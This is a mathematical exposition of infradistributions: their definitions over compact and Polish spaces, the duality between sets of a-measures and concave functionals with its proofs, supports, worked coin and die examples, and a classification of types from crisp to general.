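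6. The minimal points are weakly bounded, which means that the worst-case value h(f) is uniformly continuous in f. For every ε > 0 there is a single δ > 0 such that changing the payoffs by less than δ never changes h(f) by more than ε.
7. H is normalised, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

A set that meets the first six conditions is an inframeasure, and the normalisation formula turns it into an infradistribution unless h(0) = h(1).

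Condition 5 excludes beliefs under which a higher payoff can make the agent worse off. One example is the upper completion of the single sa-measure ((−0.5, 1), 0.5) on two states, which gives a bet f the worst-case value 0.5 − 0.5f₁ + f₂, so raising the payoff in state 1 lowers the value. Normalisation doesn't fix this. The constants 0 and 1 have worst-case values of 0.5 and 1, so normalisation subtracts 0.5 from the offset and then divides both the measure and the offset by 0.5, which gives ((−1, 2), 0). This is not an sa-measure, and it gives the payoffs (1, 0) a value of −1, below the value of 0 for the payoffs (0, 0).

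A bounded infradistribution meets a stronger version of condition 6 that puts an upper limit on the scale λ of its minimal points. For minimal points that are a-measures, this is equivalent to requiring that they all lie in some compact set. Appel and Kosoy regard the stronger condition as convenient for proofs but not essential.

A belief about a coin shows the difference. For each number s with 0 < s ≤ 1, take the a-measure with mass 1/(2s) on heads, no mass on tails and an offset of s/2. A bet that pays t on heads is then worth t/(2s) + s/2, and Murphy's best choice is s = √t, giving a worst-case value of √t. The closed convex upper completion of these pairs is an infradistribution because √t is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1. It is not bounded, because the masses grow without limit as s approaches 0. At s = 0.01, the mass is 50 and the offset is 0.005. No pair in the set has an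 offset of 0, so the condition h(0) = 0 holds only as an infimum.

### The definition for Polish spaces

If payoff functions can take any bounded range of values, the only pairs that one can add freely are those of the form (0, b′) with b′ ≥ 0. If m′(f) were non-zero for some f, a large enough positive or negative multiple cf, which is also an allowed payoff function, would make m′(cf) + b′ negative.

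| Allowed payoffs (continuous and bounded) | Pairs that one can add freely |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | All sa-measures |
| Any non-negative values | All a-measures |
| Any values | Only (0, b′) with b′ ≥ 0 |

The later definition uses a-measures from the start, with no signed measures. Upper completion now means including (m, b + b′) for every b′ ≥ 0 whenever (m, b) is in the set. A minimal point is a pair in the set whose offset b can't be lowered while m stays fixed. Lowering b as far as possible within the set therefore gives a minimal point, without Zorn's lemma.

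An infradistribution on a Polish space X is a set H of a-measures that meets five conditions:

1. H is convex.
2. H is closed.
3. H is upper complete, in the sense of containing every pair obtained from a member by raising its offset.
4. H has projected compactness, which means that the measure components of its members all lie in a compact set of measures.
5. H is normalised. It contains a pair with b = 0 and a pair with λ + b = 1, and no pair has λ + b below 1.

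In the fourth condition, Appel and Kosoy give the surrounding space as ΔX, the space of probability distributions on X. They must mean the space of finite measures, because the measure components can have any total mass.

A set of finite measures lies in a compact set if their total masses are bounded and, for every ε > 0, there is a compact region of X outside which every measure in the set has mass less than ε. If X is compact, the second condition always holds, and projected compactness reduces to a bound on λ. The later definition therefore requires the boundedness that was optional in 2020. Compactness also allows the definition to require a pair with b = 0 exactly. If offsets in H approach 0, the corresponding measures have a convergent subsequence, and H contains the limiting pair because it is closed.

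On the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, the compact regions are the finite sets. An agent that knows nothing about a whole number might want to use the set of all probability distributions on the whole numbers, but this set fails the second test because it includes distributions that put all their mass on arbitrarily large numbers. If the agent knows that the mean is at most 10, the set of distributions that satisfy this bound passes. Each of them puts at most 10/n of its mass on numbers greater than or equal to n, so each puts at least 99.5% of its mass on numbers below 2,000. Projected compactness therefore limits how much Knightian uncertainty an infradistribution can express. For the functional h, this condition amounts to a Lipschitz bound together with compact almost-support.

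### Reasons for the change

Appel and Kosoy wanted infradistributions to generalise probability distributions, which can take expectations of functions with values well outside [0, 1]. They also found sets of a-measures easier to work with in proofs, partly because a standard distance between measures matches weak convergence for ordinary measures but not for signed ones. Their main reason for preferring unrestricted payoffs was that other parts of the theory work better with them, including ways of combining infradistributions and of measuring the distance between them. Appel spent a month trying to make the [0, 1] version work well in these respects before giving up. While working on the earlier version, they had already changed their choice of upper completion about three times.

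Besides admitting the whole numbers and the real line, the move to Polish spaces improved updating. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent's observation has likelihood L(x) = x at outcome x. The observation rules out 0, so the updated belief should concern only the numbers above 0. These don't form a compact space, so under the 2020 definition Appel and Kosoy had to put 0 back in. They do form a Polish space, as one can see by adding |1/x − 1/y| to the usual distance between x and y. With this new distance, the terms of the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … no longer get closer and closer together around the missing limit 0.

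Leaving 0 out allows payoff functions that have no limit there. For example, sin(1/x) is continuous and bounded for x above 0, but it keeps oscillating between −1 and 1 as x approaches 0. The update applies the original belief to the combined payoff x·sin(1/x) + (1 − x)·g(x), where g is the payoff when the agent doesn't make the observation. The factor x shrinks the oscillations, so the combined payoff approaches g(0) and is continuous on the whole interval. The original belief can therefore give it a value.

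Appel and Kosoy considered also allowing discontinuous payoff functions, as ordinary probability theory does. An agent could then update on any measurable event without a continuous likelihood function. But to keep sets and functionals equivalent, they would have had to admit measures that are additive only over finitely many disjoint sets. Such a measure can give every whole number a mass of 0 and the set of all whole numbers a mass of 1. Appel expected these measures to cause subtle problems throughout the theory, and the two kept to continuous payoffs.

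### What the change cost

If an agent's utilities always lie between 0 and 1, the later definition makes distinctions that the agent can never use. Let one belief contain only ((1, 0), 0), and let another contain ((1, 0), 0), ((0.5, 0.2), 0.5) and their mixtures. After upper completion, both are infradistributions in the later sense. They are different because the first gives the payoff function (2, 0) a value of 2 and the second gives it 1.5. For payoffs between 0 and 1, both always give the payoff in state 1, and the 2020 definition treats them as the same. Any bounded infradistribution of the 2020 kind has at least one counterpart under the later definition. Taking the closed convex hull of its minimal points and then adding only the pairs with higher offsets gives one such counterpart. As the example shows, there may be others that agree with it on every payoff function between 0 and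 1.

Normalisation also lost its original justification. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, the conditions h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 fix the values of the worst and best possible payoff functions, much as one rescales a utility function to run from 0 to 1. Without limits on payoffs, the constant 1 is no longer the best possible payoff function, so one could just as well require h(−1) = −1, which would often give a different result. For example, the earlier belief about three states, after the update with g = 0, contains one a-measure with λ = 1 and another with λ = 2, both with b = 0. It has h(1) = 1 but h(−1) = −2, so normalising at −1 would halve both measures.

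Appel also mentions a class called isotonic infradistributions, which is closely linked to proper scoring rules (rules that reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe) but works well only for payoffs in [0, 1]. Appel and Kosoy accepted these drawbacks and kept h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, but acknowledged that someone might find a normalisation with better properties.

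## The duality between sets and concave functionals

A set of a-measures gives every payoff function a worst-case value. Appel and Kosoy prove that these values determine the set, and that five properties identify the value assignments that come from an infradistribution. One can therefore equivalently define an infradistribution as a functional h with these properties, without mentioning measures.

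### The functional definition

Let X be a Polish space, and write d(f, f′) for the largest gap between two payoff functions f and f′. In functional form, an infradistribution is a map h from the bounded continuous functions on X to the real numbers with five properties:

1. Monotonicity: if f′ ≥ f at every outcome, then h(f′) ≥ h(f).
2. Concavity: h(q·f + (1 − q)·f′) ≥ q·h(f) + (1 − q)·h(f′) for every q between 0 and 1.
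3. Normalisation: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
4. Lipschitz continuity: there is a number L such that |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ L·d(f, f′) for all f and f′.
5. Compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact region C of X such that |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε·d(f, f′) whenever f and f′ agree on C.

Compact almost-support generalises a fact about ordinary probability. Every probability distribution on the real line has at least 99% of its mass in some bounded interval. If two payoff functions agree on that interval, their expected values differ by at most 1% of the largest gap between the functions. On a compact space, the condition always holds because the compact set C can be the whole space.

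In the earlier whole-number example, every distribution with mean at most 10 puts at most 0.5% of its mass on numbers from 2,000 upwards. If f and f′ agree below 2,000, replacing f with f′ changes each expected value by at most 0.005·d(f, f′), so the worst case over these distributions changes by no more than that either. By contrast, an agent that knows nothing about the number has h(f) = inf f(n), the greatest lower bound of the payoffs. It values the constant payoff 1 at 1, but if the payoff drops to 0 outside some finite region, the value drops to 0 however large the region is, so the condition fails for every ε below 1.

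### The theorem and its two maps

The map from sets to functionals is the worst-case expectation:

h(f) = inf of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H

The map in the other direction collects every pair that never undercuts h:

H = {(m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every bounded continuous f}

By the theorem, the first map turns every infradistribution in set form into one in functional form, the second does the reverse, and the two maps are inverses of each other.

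Geometrically, a pair (m, b) defines a flat surface over the space of payoff functions, with height m(f) + b at f. The set H consists of the surfaces that lie on or above the graph of h. Lowering b lowers the surface, and a minimal point is a surface that can't be lowered any further without falling below the graph somewhere. Equivalently, each f excludes the pairs with m(f) + b < h(f), and H consists of the pairs that no f excludes. For the coin with a bias between 0.2 and 0.6, two bets were enough to recover the interval of biases, but in general it takes infinitely many.

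For a given measure m, the smallest offset that the second map allows is

β(m) = sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)]

so H contains (m, b) exactly when b ≥ β(m). If β(m) is infinite, m doesn't appear in H with any offset.

The three-state belief from earlier provides a test. After the update with g = 1, it contained the a-measures ((0.125, 0.375), 0.5) and ((0.75, 0.25), 0), so for payoffs f₁ and f₂,

h(f) = min(0.125f₁ + 0.375f₂ + 0.5, 0.75f₁ + 0.25f₂)

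Let m = (0.5, 0.3). The bet (0.8, 0) is worth 0.6 under both a-measures, so h gives it 0.6, while m gives it 0.4. The offset for m must therefore be at least 0.2. No other bet requires a larger offset, because mixing the two a-measures with weights 0.4 and 0.6 gives ((0.5, 0.3), 0.2), and any bet's value under a mixture is at least the smaller of its values under the two a-measures. So β(m) = 0.2, which is the mixture's offset, even though the formula for h uses only the two original a-measures.

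In convex analysis, the formula for β is a Legendre–Fenchel conjugate. The conjugate of a convex function k is k*(m) = sup over f of [m(f) − k(f)]. To apply it here, let k(f) = −h(−f), the lowest price at which the agent would sell the bet f. This k is convex because h is concave, and

k*(m) = sup over f of [m(f) + h(−f)] = sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)] = β(m)

where the middle step replaces f by −f, which is harmless because f ranges over all bounded continuous functions. Appel and Kosoy write the second map as H = {(m, b) : b ≥ k*(m)}, and they call the theorem LF-duality after the conjugate.

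### From a set to a functional

Suppose H meets the five conditions on the set side. By projected compactness, the measures in H have total mass at most L, for some finite L. Since offsets are never negative, m(f) + b can't fall below −L times the largest absolute payoff, so h(f) is finite.

Monotonicity holds because the measures in H have no negative mass. Raising a payoff can't lower m(f) + b for any pair, so it can't lower the infimum.

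To see that h is concave, consider a mixture of two bets. Under each pair, the value of the mixture is the same mixture of the two bets' values. Murphy must choose one pair for the whole mixture. He could make the total at least as low if he could choose a separate pair for each bet, so h(q·f + (1 − q)·f′) ≥ q·h(f) + (1 − q)·h(f′).

Normalisation of h restates normalisation of H, because h(0) is the infimum of b and h(1) is the infimum of λ + b.

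Replacing f by f′ changes m(f) by at most λ·d(f, f′) ≤ L·d(f, f′). Since each pair's value changes by at most L·d(f, f′), the infimum does too, so h is Lipschitz.

Projected compactness also implies that, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set C outside which every measure in H has mass less than ε. If f and f′ agree on C, only the mass outside C contributes to the difference between m(f) and m(f′), so they differ by at most ε·d(f, f′). The same bound holds for h, so h has compact almost-support.

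### Recovering the set

Every pair (m, b) in H satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff function f, because h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over H. It remains to show that any pair (m*, b*) outside H violates this inequality for some f.

As in the earlier proof for payoffs in [0, 1], the Hahn–Banach theorem provides a continuous linear map that separates the closed convex set H from (m*, b*). Under weak convergence, every continuous linear map on pairs has the form m(f) + c·b, for some bounded continuous f and some number c. There is therefore a number r such that

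m*(f) + c·b* < r ≤ m(f) + c·b for every (m, b) in H

Upper completeness again rules out a negative c, since raising b would then send the right-hand side to minus infinity.

If c is positive, divide by it. The payoff function f/c then has m*(f/c) + b* < h(f/c), and (m*, b*) fails the test.

If c = 0, the inequality reduces to m*(f) < r ≤ m(f) for every measure m in H, and the offset b* might be large enough to cancel the difference. Multiplying the payoffs by a large enough number t makes the difference exceed b*. Offsets in H are at least 0, so h(tf) ≥ t·r. The excluded pair gives tf the value t·m*(f) + b*, which is below t·r when t exceeds b*/(r − m*(f)).

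For example, let H represent certainty that a coin is fair. The pair ((0.6, 0.4), 10) lies outside H, but no bet with payoffs between 0 and 1 can show this, because the offset of 10 is larger than any difference the odds could make. The bet (0, 200) does show it, since it is worth 100 on a fair coin but only 0.4 × 200 + 10 = 90 under the pair.

### Recovering the functional

Now start with a functional h that has the five properties, and let H be the set of pairs that pass the test. All of them are a-measures. Testing with f = 0 gives b ≥ h(0) = 0. If f is never negative, then for every t > 0,

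t·m(f) + b ≥ h(tf) ≥ h(0) = 0

Dividing by t and letting t grow gives m(f) ≥ 0, so m has no negative mass. This step uses monotonicity. Without it, a flat surface above the graph could slope downwards as payoffs rise.

Every pair in H gives a payoff function f₀ at least h(f₀). To show that the infimum is exactly h(f₀), we need a pair that gives f₀ this value. Because h is concave and continuous, the Hahn–Banach theorem provides a flat surface that touches its graph at f₀ and lies on or above it everywhere else. In other words, there is a continuous linear functional φ with

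h(f) ≤ h(f₀) + φ(f − f₀) for every f

Such a φ is a supergradient of h at f₀. For a smooth function of one variable, φ is the slope of the tangent, and at a kink several slopes satisfy the inequality. Setting b = h(f₀) − φ(f₀) turns the inequality into φ(f) + b ≥ h(f), with equality at f₀.

The calculation that ruled out negative mass also shows that φ(f) ≥ 0 whenever f ≥ 0. For the constant function −t, we have −t·φ(1) + b ≥ h(−t) ≥ −L·t, and dividing by t and letting t → ∞ gives φ(1) ≤ L. To prove compact almost-support, let f take values between 0 and 1 and vanish on the compact set C corresponding to ε. Then −t·φ(f) + b ≥ h(−tf) ≥ −ε·t, and the same limit gives φ(f) ≤ ε.

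It remains to show that φ comes from a measure. By the Daniell–Stone theorem, a positive linear functional φ comes from a countably additive measure if φ(fₙ) approaches 0 whenever payoff functions fₙ decrease to 0 at every outcome. Suppose fₙ is such a sequence, with f₁ at most M, and let C be the compact region for a given ε. By Dini's theorem, continuous functions that decrease to 0 at each point of a compact region do so uniformly, so fₙ is at most ε throughout C once n is large enough. The part of fₙ up to ε then contributes at most ε·L to φ(fₙ). The excess above ε is zero on C and never exceeds M, so it contributes at most ε·M. The total is at most ε·(L + M), and since ε was arbitrary, φ(fₙ) approaches 0.

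So φ is integration against a measure m, and the pair (m, b) belongs to H and satisfies m(f₀) + b = h(f₀). The infimum is therefore a minimum, and applying the first map to H gives h.

H also meets the conditions on the set side. For each f, the pairs satisfying m(f) + b ≥ h(f) form a closed convex set, and the inequality still holds when b increases, so H is closed, convex and upper complete. By the same calculations that bounded φ, every measure in H has total mass at most L and mass at most ε outside C, which is projected compactness. The pairs that touch the graph of h at the constants 0 and 1 have b = 0 and λ + b = 1 respectively, as normalisation requires.

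### A mistake in the original proof

When Appel and Kosoy first proved the theorem for Polish spaces, they assumed that every continuous linear functional on the bounded continuous functions comes from a measure. Appel later found that this had broken the proof. His counterexample, on the whole numbers, is

h(f) = lim inf of f(n) as n → ∞

which is the lowest level that the payoffs keep returning to, however far out one looks. It is monotone, concave and normalised, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

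No set of a-measures represents h. Let fₙ be 0 on the numbers from 0 to n and 1 on all larger numbers, so that h(fₙ) = 1 for every n. Every pair (m, b) in a representing set would then satisfy m(fₙ) + b ≥ 1 for every n. But m(fₙ) is the mass that m assigns to numbers above n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so b would have to be at least 1. Then h(0) would also be at least 1, but h(0) = 0.

Compact almost-support excludes this functional, since changing payoffs outside a finite region can change its value completely. So the theorem with all five conditions is still correct, and its proof only needs an added argument that the supergradients are countably additive.

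In the repair, Appel also identified which functionals have a representation when compact almost-support isn't assumed. Let h be monotone and concave, with h(0) ≥ 0 and Lipschitz constant at most 1. Then a set of a-measures represents h exactly when h respects decreasing limits, meaning that h(fₙ) approaches h(f) whenever fₙ decreases at every outcome to a continuous payoff function f. The lim inf functional doesn't meet this condition, but inf f(n) does, and the set of all probability distributions on the whole numbers represents it. However, inf f(n) doesn't respect increasing limits. If fₙ pays 1 up to n and 0 afterwards, fₙ increases to the constant 1, but the functional's value stays at 0. Respecting increasing limits keeps the representing set small enough for compactness arguments.

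### Supports

An ε-almost-support is a closed region B such that |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε·d(f, f′) whenever f and f′ agree on B. The region C in the definition of compact almost-support is an example. If the inequality holds with ε = 0, B is a support, and h does not depend on payoffs outside it.

Every infradistribution has a smallest support. Appel and Kosoy prove this on the functional side by showing that the intersection of two supports is a support, extending the result to countable intersections using compact almost-supports, and reducing arbitrary intersections to countable ones. They were fairly sure that the smallest support is the closure of the union of the supports of all the measures in H, but they hadn't proved it.

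The duality gives a short proof of both claims. Suppose B is an ε-almost-support, and let f take values between 0 and 1 and vanish on B. For any (m, b) in H and any t > 0,

−t·m(f) + b ≥ h(−tf) ≥ −ε·t

so m(f) ≤ ε + b/t, and letting t grow gives m(f) ≤ ε. Functions of this kind can approximate the indicator of the region outside B from below, so m has mass at most ε there. Conversely, if every measure in H has mass at most ε outside B, then B is an ε-almost-support, by the argument used for the map from sets to functionals. With ε = 0, a closed region is a support exactly when it contains all the mass of every measure in H. The smallest such region is the closure that Appel and Kosoy described.

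There may be no smallest almost-support. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], the intervals [0, 0.99] and [0.01, 1] are both 0.01-almost-supports, but their intersection leaves out 2% of the mass. A functional without compact almost-support may not even have a smallest exact support. For the lim inf functional, the numbers from n upwards form a support for every n, but no number belongs to all of these supports.

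### A dictionary

| Set H | Functional h |
|---|---|
| A pair (m, b) in H | A flat surface on or above the graph of h |
| A minimal point | A flat surface that can't go any lower |
| Convexity | Concavity |
| No negative mass | Monotonicity |
| Smallest b is 0 | h(0) = 0 |
| Smallest λ + b is 1 | h(1) = 1 |
| Least upper bound on λ | Lipschitz constant |
| Projected compactness | Lipschitz continuity and compact almost-support |
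| Every measure has mass at most ε outside B | B is an ε-almost-support |
| H₁ contains H₂ | h₁(f) ≤ h₂(f) for every f |
| One probability distribution μ, with every offset b ≥ 0 | h is linear |

The infimum over any set of pairs is concave in f, even if the set is not convex. Convexity matters when recovering the set from h, because only one closed, convex, upper-complete set corresponds to each h.

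For the last row, suppose h is linear. If a measure m differs from h on some payoff function f, then h − m is positive at either f or −f, and scaling the function up makes the difference as large as we like. So β(m) is infinite for every measure except the one that agrees with h everywhere. That measure has total mass h(1) = 1, which makes it a probability distribution, and its smallest offset is 0. The functional of an infradistribution therefore satisfies the same conditions as that of a probability distribution, except that it has to be concave rather than linear. Appel and Kosoy see this as the main reason so many concepts from probability theory carry over.

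### A curved example

For the coin with a bias between 0.2 and 0.6, h is the minimum of two linear functions, so its graph consists of two flat pieces. A curved graph requires infinitely many linear or affine functions. For a fair coin, let

h(f) = −ln E[exp(−f)] = −ln(0.5·exp(−f(H)) + 0.5·exp(−f(T)))

Since exp(−f) is largest where the payoff is smallest, h gives low payoffs more weight than an ordinary average does. In finance, −h is known as the entropic risk measure. It follows from the formula that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, that raising a payoff raises h, and that adding a constant c to both payoffs adds c to h.

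The offsets in the corresponding set are Kullback–Leibler divergences. The divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

D(q‖p) = sum over x of q(x)·ln(q(x)/p(x))

It is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise. Let p be the fair coin, and for each bet f let p_f be the distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(−f(x)), which shifts probability towards the worse outcome. Substituting p_f into the definition of the divergence gives, for every q,

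q(f) + D(q‖p) = h(f) + D(q‖p_f)

The right-hand side is smallest when q = p_f, where it equals h(f). So h(f) is the minimum of q(f) + D(q‖p) over all distributions q, and Murphy's best choice is p_f. h is concave because it is a minimum of affine functions.

For the bet (0, 1), which pays 1 on tails, p_f is proportional to (1, exp(−1)), which normalizes to about (0.731, 0.269). The table compares p_f with some of Murphy's other options.

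| Chance of heads under q | Expected payoff | Offset D(q‖p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.420 |
| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The smallest total matches the formula, which gives −ln(0.5 + 0.5·exp(−1)) ≈ 0.380. Murphy may choose any odds, but the further he moves from the fair coin, the more he must add to the agent's expected value.

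The reverse map gives the same offsets. Rearranging the identity gives h(f) − q(f) = D(q‖p) − D(q‖p_f), which is at most D(q‖p). If q gives both sides of the coin positive probability, the bet f(x) = −ln(q(x)/p(x)) has p_f = q and attains this bound, so β(q) = D(q‖p). If q assigns probability 1 to heads, the bets (0, t) come arbitrarily close to the bound of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 as t grows, but no bounded payoff reaches it. The pair ((1, 0), ln 2) is therefore a minimal point that Murphy never chooses. Measures whose total mass λ differs from 1 don't appear in H, because h(c) − λc = (1 − λ)·c is unbounded as c varies.

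The curvature makes the agent more cautious as the stakes rise. A bet that pays 0.1 on tails is worth about 0.0488, which is 97.5% of its expected value of 0.05. A bet that pays 1 is worth 76% of its expected value, and a bet that pays 10 is worth about 0.693, or 14%. By contrast, with the interval of biases from the first section, multiplying the payoffs by 10 multiplies the value by 10.

On an infinite space, the same formula shows that compact almost-support is quite a strong condition. Let p give each whole number n the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The distribution concentrated on n has divergence (n + 1)·ln 2 from p, which is finite, so H contains a unit mass at each n and projected compactness fails. Compact almost-support fails too, because lowering the payoff from 0 to −t outside a finite region lowers h by nearly t when t is large enough, however improbable the outcomes outside that region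 are.

Appel later adopted a weaker condition that admits this functional. The region C may depend on a payoff bound B as well as on ε, and |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε must hold whenever f and f′ agree on C and stay between −B and B. With payoffs in that range, p gives at most B, and a pair with an offset above 2B gives more than B. Murphy can therefore ignore every distribution whose divergence exceeds 2B, and the rest lie in a compact set. In general, the weaker condition corresponds to requiring compactness only for the measures whose minimal offsets stay below a given bound.

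### Payoffs between 0 and 1

In the original theorem, infradistributions in the August 2020 sense correspond one to one with functionals that are concave, monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous. The space is compact, so the theorem needs no compact almost-support condition, and every continuous linear functional comes from a measure.

To apply conjugates, Appel and Kosoy set h(f) to minus infinity if f takes a value outside [0, 1]. Upper completion gives the same value. If f(x) > 1 at some outcome x, adding c times the sa-measure with mass −1 at x and offset 1 changes the value of f by c·(1 − f(x)), which goes to minus infinity as c grows. If f(x) < 0, adding more and more mass at x also sends the value of f to minus infinity.

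Uniform continuity can replace the Lipschitz bound only because the payoffs have a limited range. Suppose a concave functional on all bounded continuous functions never changes by more than 1 when payoffs change by at most δ. If it falls at some rate in one direction, concavity makes it keep falling at least that fast in that direction. At a rate above 1/δ, it would fall by more than 1 over a payoff change of δ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/δ. With payoffs in [0, 1], a steep fall can start so close to the edge of the domain that it ends before breaking the bound. Under the earlier belief about a coin, a payoff of t on heads has value √t, which is uniformly continuous in t but has unbounded slope near t = 0.

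This functional has no supergradient at t = 0, because a line touching the graph there would have to be vertical. This is why H contained pairs with offsets close to 0 but none with offset 0. The proof for [0, 1] therefore can't assume that every point on the graph has a flat surface touching it. It uses the more general fact that a concave functional of this kind is the infimum of the flat surfaces above it, even at points where none of them touches the graph.

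Appel and Kosoy preferred uniform continuity to Lipschitz continuity because a uniform limit of uniformly continuous functionals is always uniformly continuous. In the same example, Murphy chose a number s between 0 and 1, which gave a mass of 1/(2s) on heads and an offset of s/2. If he can only choose s ≥ 1/n, the functional has Lipschitz constant n/2 and stays within 1/(2n) of √t. As n grows, these functionals converge uniformly to √t, which isn't Lipschitz. The Lipschitz functionals correspond to the bounded infradistributions.

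### Measurable payoffs

The proof also shows why discontinuous payoffs would require finitely additive measures on the set side of the duality. The supergradients would still exist and be positive, but Dini's theorem would no longer apply, so the proof that they are countably additive would fail.

The duality can fail for measurable payoffs even on a compact space if the a-measures must be countably additive. On [0, 1], let h(f) be the lim inf of f(x) as x approaches 0 from above. If f is continuous, h(f) = f(0), so the point mass at 0 represents h. For measurable payoffs, h is still monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz, but it equals 1 for a bet that pays 1 when 0 < x < 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, these bets decrease to 0 at every point while their value stays at 1, so no set of countably additive a-measures can represent h. The finitely additive measures that represent h assign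 mass 1 to every interval (0, 1/n), although no point belongs to all of these intervals.

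## Types of infradistribution, from crisp to general

An ordinary expected value doubles when every payoff doubles, and rises by c when every payoff rises by c. The functional h of an infradistribution need not do either. Appel and Kosoy classify infradistributions by how much of this behaviour h keeps. By duality, each of their laws for h corresponds to a condition on the minimal points, and most of these conditions concern only the scale λ and the offset b.

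| Type | Law for h | Minimal points | Also belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 | – |
| 1-Lipschitz | h(f) and h(f′) differ by at most d(f, f′) | λ ≤ 1 | – |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 | 1-Lipschitz |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every constant c | λ = 1 | 1-Lipschitz |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 and every constant c | λ = 1 and b = 0 | All of the above |
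| Sharp | h(f) = minimum of f over a compact set C of outcomes | All probability distributions on C, with b = 0 | All of the above |

### Scaling from 0 and scaling from 1

An infradistribution is homogeneous exactly when b = 0 at every minimal point. The smallest offset that H allows with a measure m is β(m) = sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)]. If h is homogeneous, the bracket is 0 at f = 0, so β(m) is at least 0. If the bracket were positive for some f, replacing f by af would multiply it by a, so β(m) would be infinite and m would not appear in H. Every measure in H therefore has β(m) = 0. Conversely, if b = 0 at every minimal point, h(f) is the infimum of m(f) over those points, and multiplying f by a multiplies this infimum by a.

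The three-state belief after the update with g = 0 is an example of a homogeneous infradistribution. It contains the measures (0.25, 0.75) and (1.5, 0.5), both with b = 0. A bet that pays 1 in state 2 is worth 0.5, and a bet that pays 10 there is worth 5. A homogeneous infradistribution is in effect a set of measures, so it would suit someone who accepts total masses other than 1 but objects to guaranteed payoffs. Appel found little use for the type beyond updating.

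Cohomogeneous infradistributions scale in the same way, but starting from a sure payoff of 1 instead of 0. Let u(f) = h(1 + f) − 1, which is the change in value when the agent adds f to a sure payoff of 1. The cohomogeneous law is equivalent to u(af) = a·u(f). Under a pair (m, b), the change is

m(1 + f) + b − 1 = m(f) + (λ + b − 1)

so λ + b − 1 acts as the offset for u. The argument for homogeneous infradistributions then shows that this offset is 0 at every minimal point, which gives λ + b = 1.

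After the update with g = 1, the three-state belief contains ((0.125, 0.375), 0.5) and ((0.75, 0.25), 0). Reducing a sure payoff of 1 to 0 in state 2 gives the payoffs (1, 0), which are worth 0.625, a drop of 0.375. Reducing it to 0.5 instead gives (1, 0.5), which is worth 0.8125, and the drop of 0.1875 is half as large. Scaling payoffs towards 0 doesn't scale their value in proportion. The payoffs (0.5, 0) are worth 0.375, which is more than half of 0.625.

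The lottery reading of the g = 1 update therefore extends to every cohomogeneous infradistribution, with λ as the chance of playing the bet.

### Limits on the total mass

The Lipschitz constant of h is the least upper bound on λ, so h is 1-Lipschitz exactly when no minimal point has a total mass above 1. An example on two states is

h(f) = min(0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂, 0.1f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.6)

The second pair has λ = 0.5 and λ + b = 1.1, so this h is neither cohomogeneous nor C-additive. The bound matters when an agent applies an operation repeatedly, because Lipschitz constants multiply. Ten steps with constant 2 can increase an error from 0.001 to about 1, while steps with constant 1 never increase it.

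For C-additive infradistributions, the law for constants alone is enough. Suppose h(c) = c for every real number c. Every pair in H gives the constant c at least this value, so λc + b ≥ c, or

(1 − λ)·c ≤ b for every c

The inequality would fail for large positive c if λ were below 1, and for large negative c if λ were above 1, so λ = 1 throughout H. Each pair's value at c + f is then c more than its value at f, so h(c + f) = h(f) + c.

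The proof needs constants of any size, so h(c) = c is a much weaker condition when payoffs are restricted to [0, 1]. The belief after the update with g = 1 satisfies h(c) = c for every constant c between 0 and 1. However, it gives (0.8, 0) the value 0.6 and (1, 0.2) the value 0.7, so adding 0.2 to both payoffs adds only 0.1 to the value.

The functional −ln E[exp(−f)] for a fair coin is C-additive. Its minimal points all have λ = 1, though b usually isn't 0.

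### Crisp and sharp beliefs

Setting c = 0 in the crisp law gives the homogeneous law, and setting a = 1 gives the C-additive law, so the minimal points have b = 0 and λ = 1. These points are ordinary probability distributions, and projected compactness makes the set of them compact. A crisp infradistribution is therefore the worst-case expectation over a compact convex set of probability distributions, a case that researchers in imprecise probability had already studied in depth. The coin with a bias between 0.2 and 0.6 is crisp. A bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails is worth 0.2, so one that pays 5 on heads and 3 on tails is worth 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4.

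In a sharp infradistribution, Murphy picks the worst outcome from a compact set C. For example, if an agent knows only that a die landed on 1 or 6, then h(f) = min(f(1), f(6)). The expectation of f under any probability distribution on C is an average of f's values on C, so it is at least their minimum, and the point mass on the worst outcome attains that minimum. The distributions on C also form a compact convex set, so by the duality they are exactly the minimal points. C can be any non-empty compact set and need not be convex.

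Sharp infradistributions are the counterpart of point masses. Appel and Kosoy show that a sharp infradistribution is not a mixture of two different crisp ones, just as a point mass is not a mixture of two different probability distributions. Mixing crisp infradistributions averages their functionals, which is the same as averaging every member of one set with every member of the other. Suppose that averaging sets A and B, with positive weights, gives the set of all distributions on C. No member of A can put mass outside C, because some average would then put mass there too. For each x in C, the point mass at x must be an average of a member of A and a member of B, which is possible only if both members are that point mass. So A contains every point mass on C, and by convexity and closure it contains every distribution on C. The same argument applies to B, so A and B are equal.

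Appel and Kosoy thought that there were almost certainly other crisp infradistributions with this property. On three states, one is

h(f) = min(f₁, (f₂ + f₃)/2)

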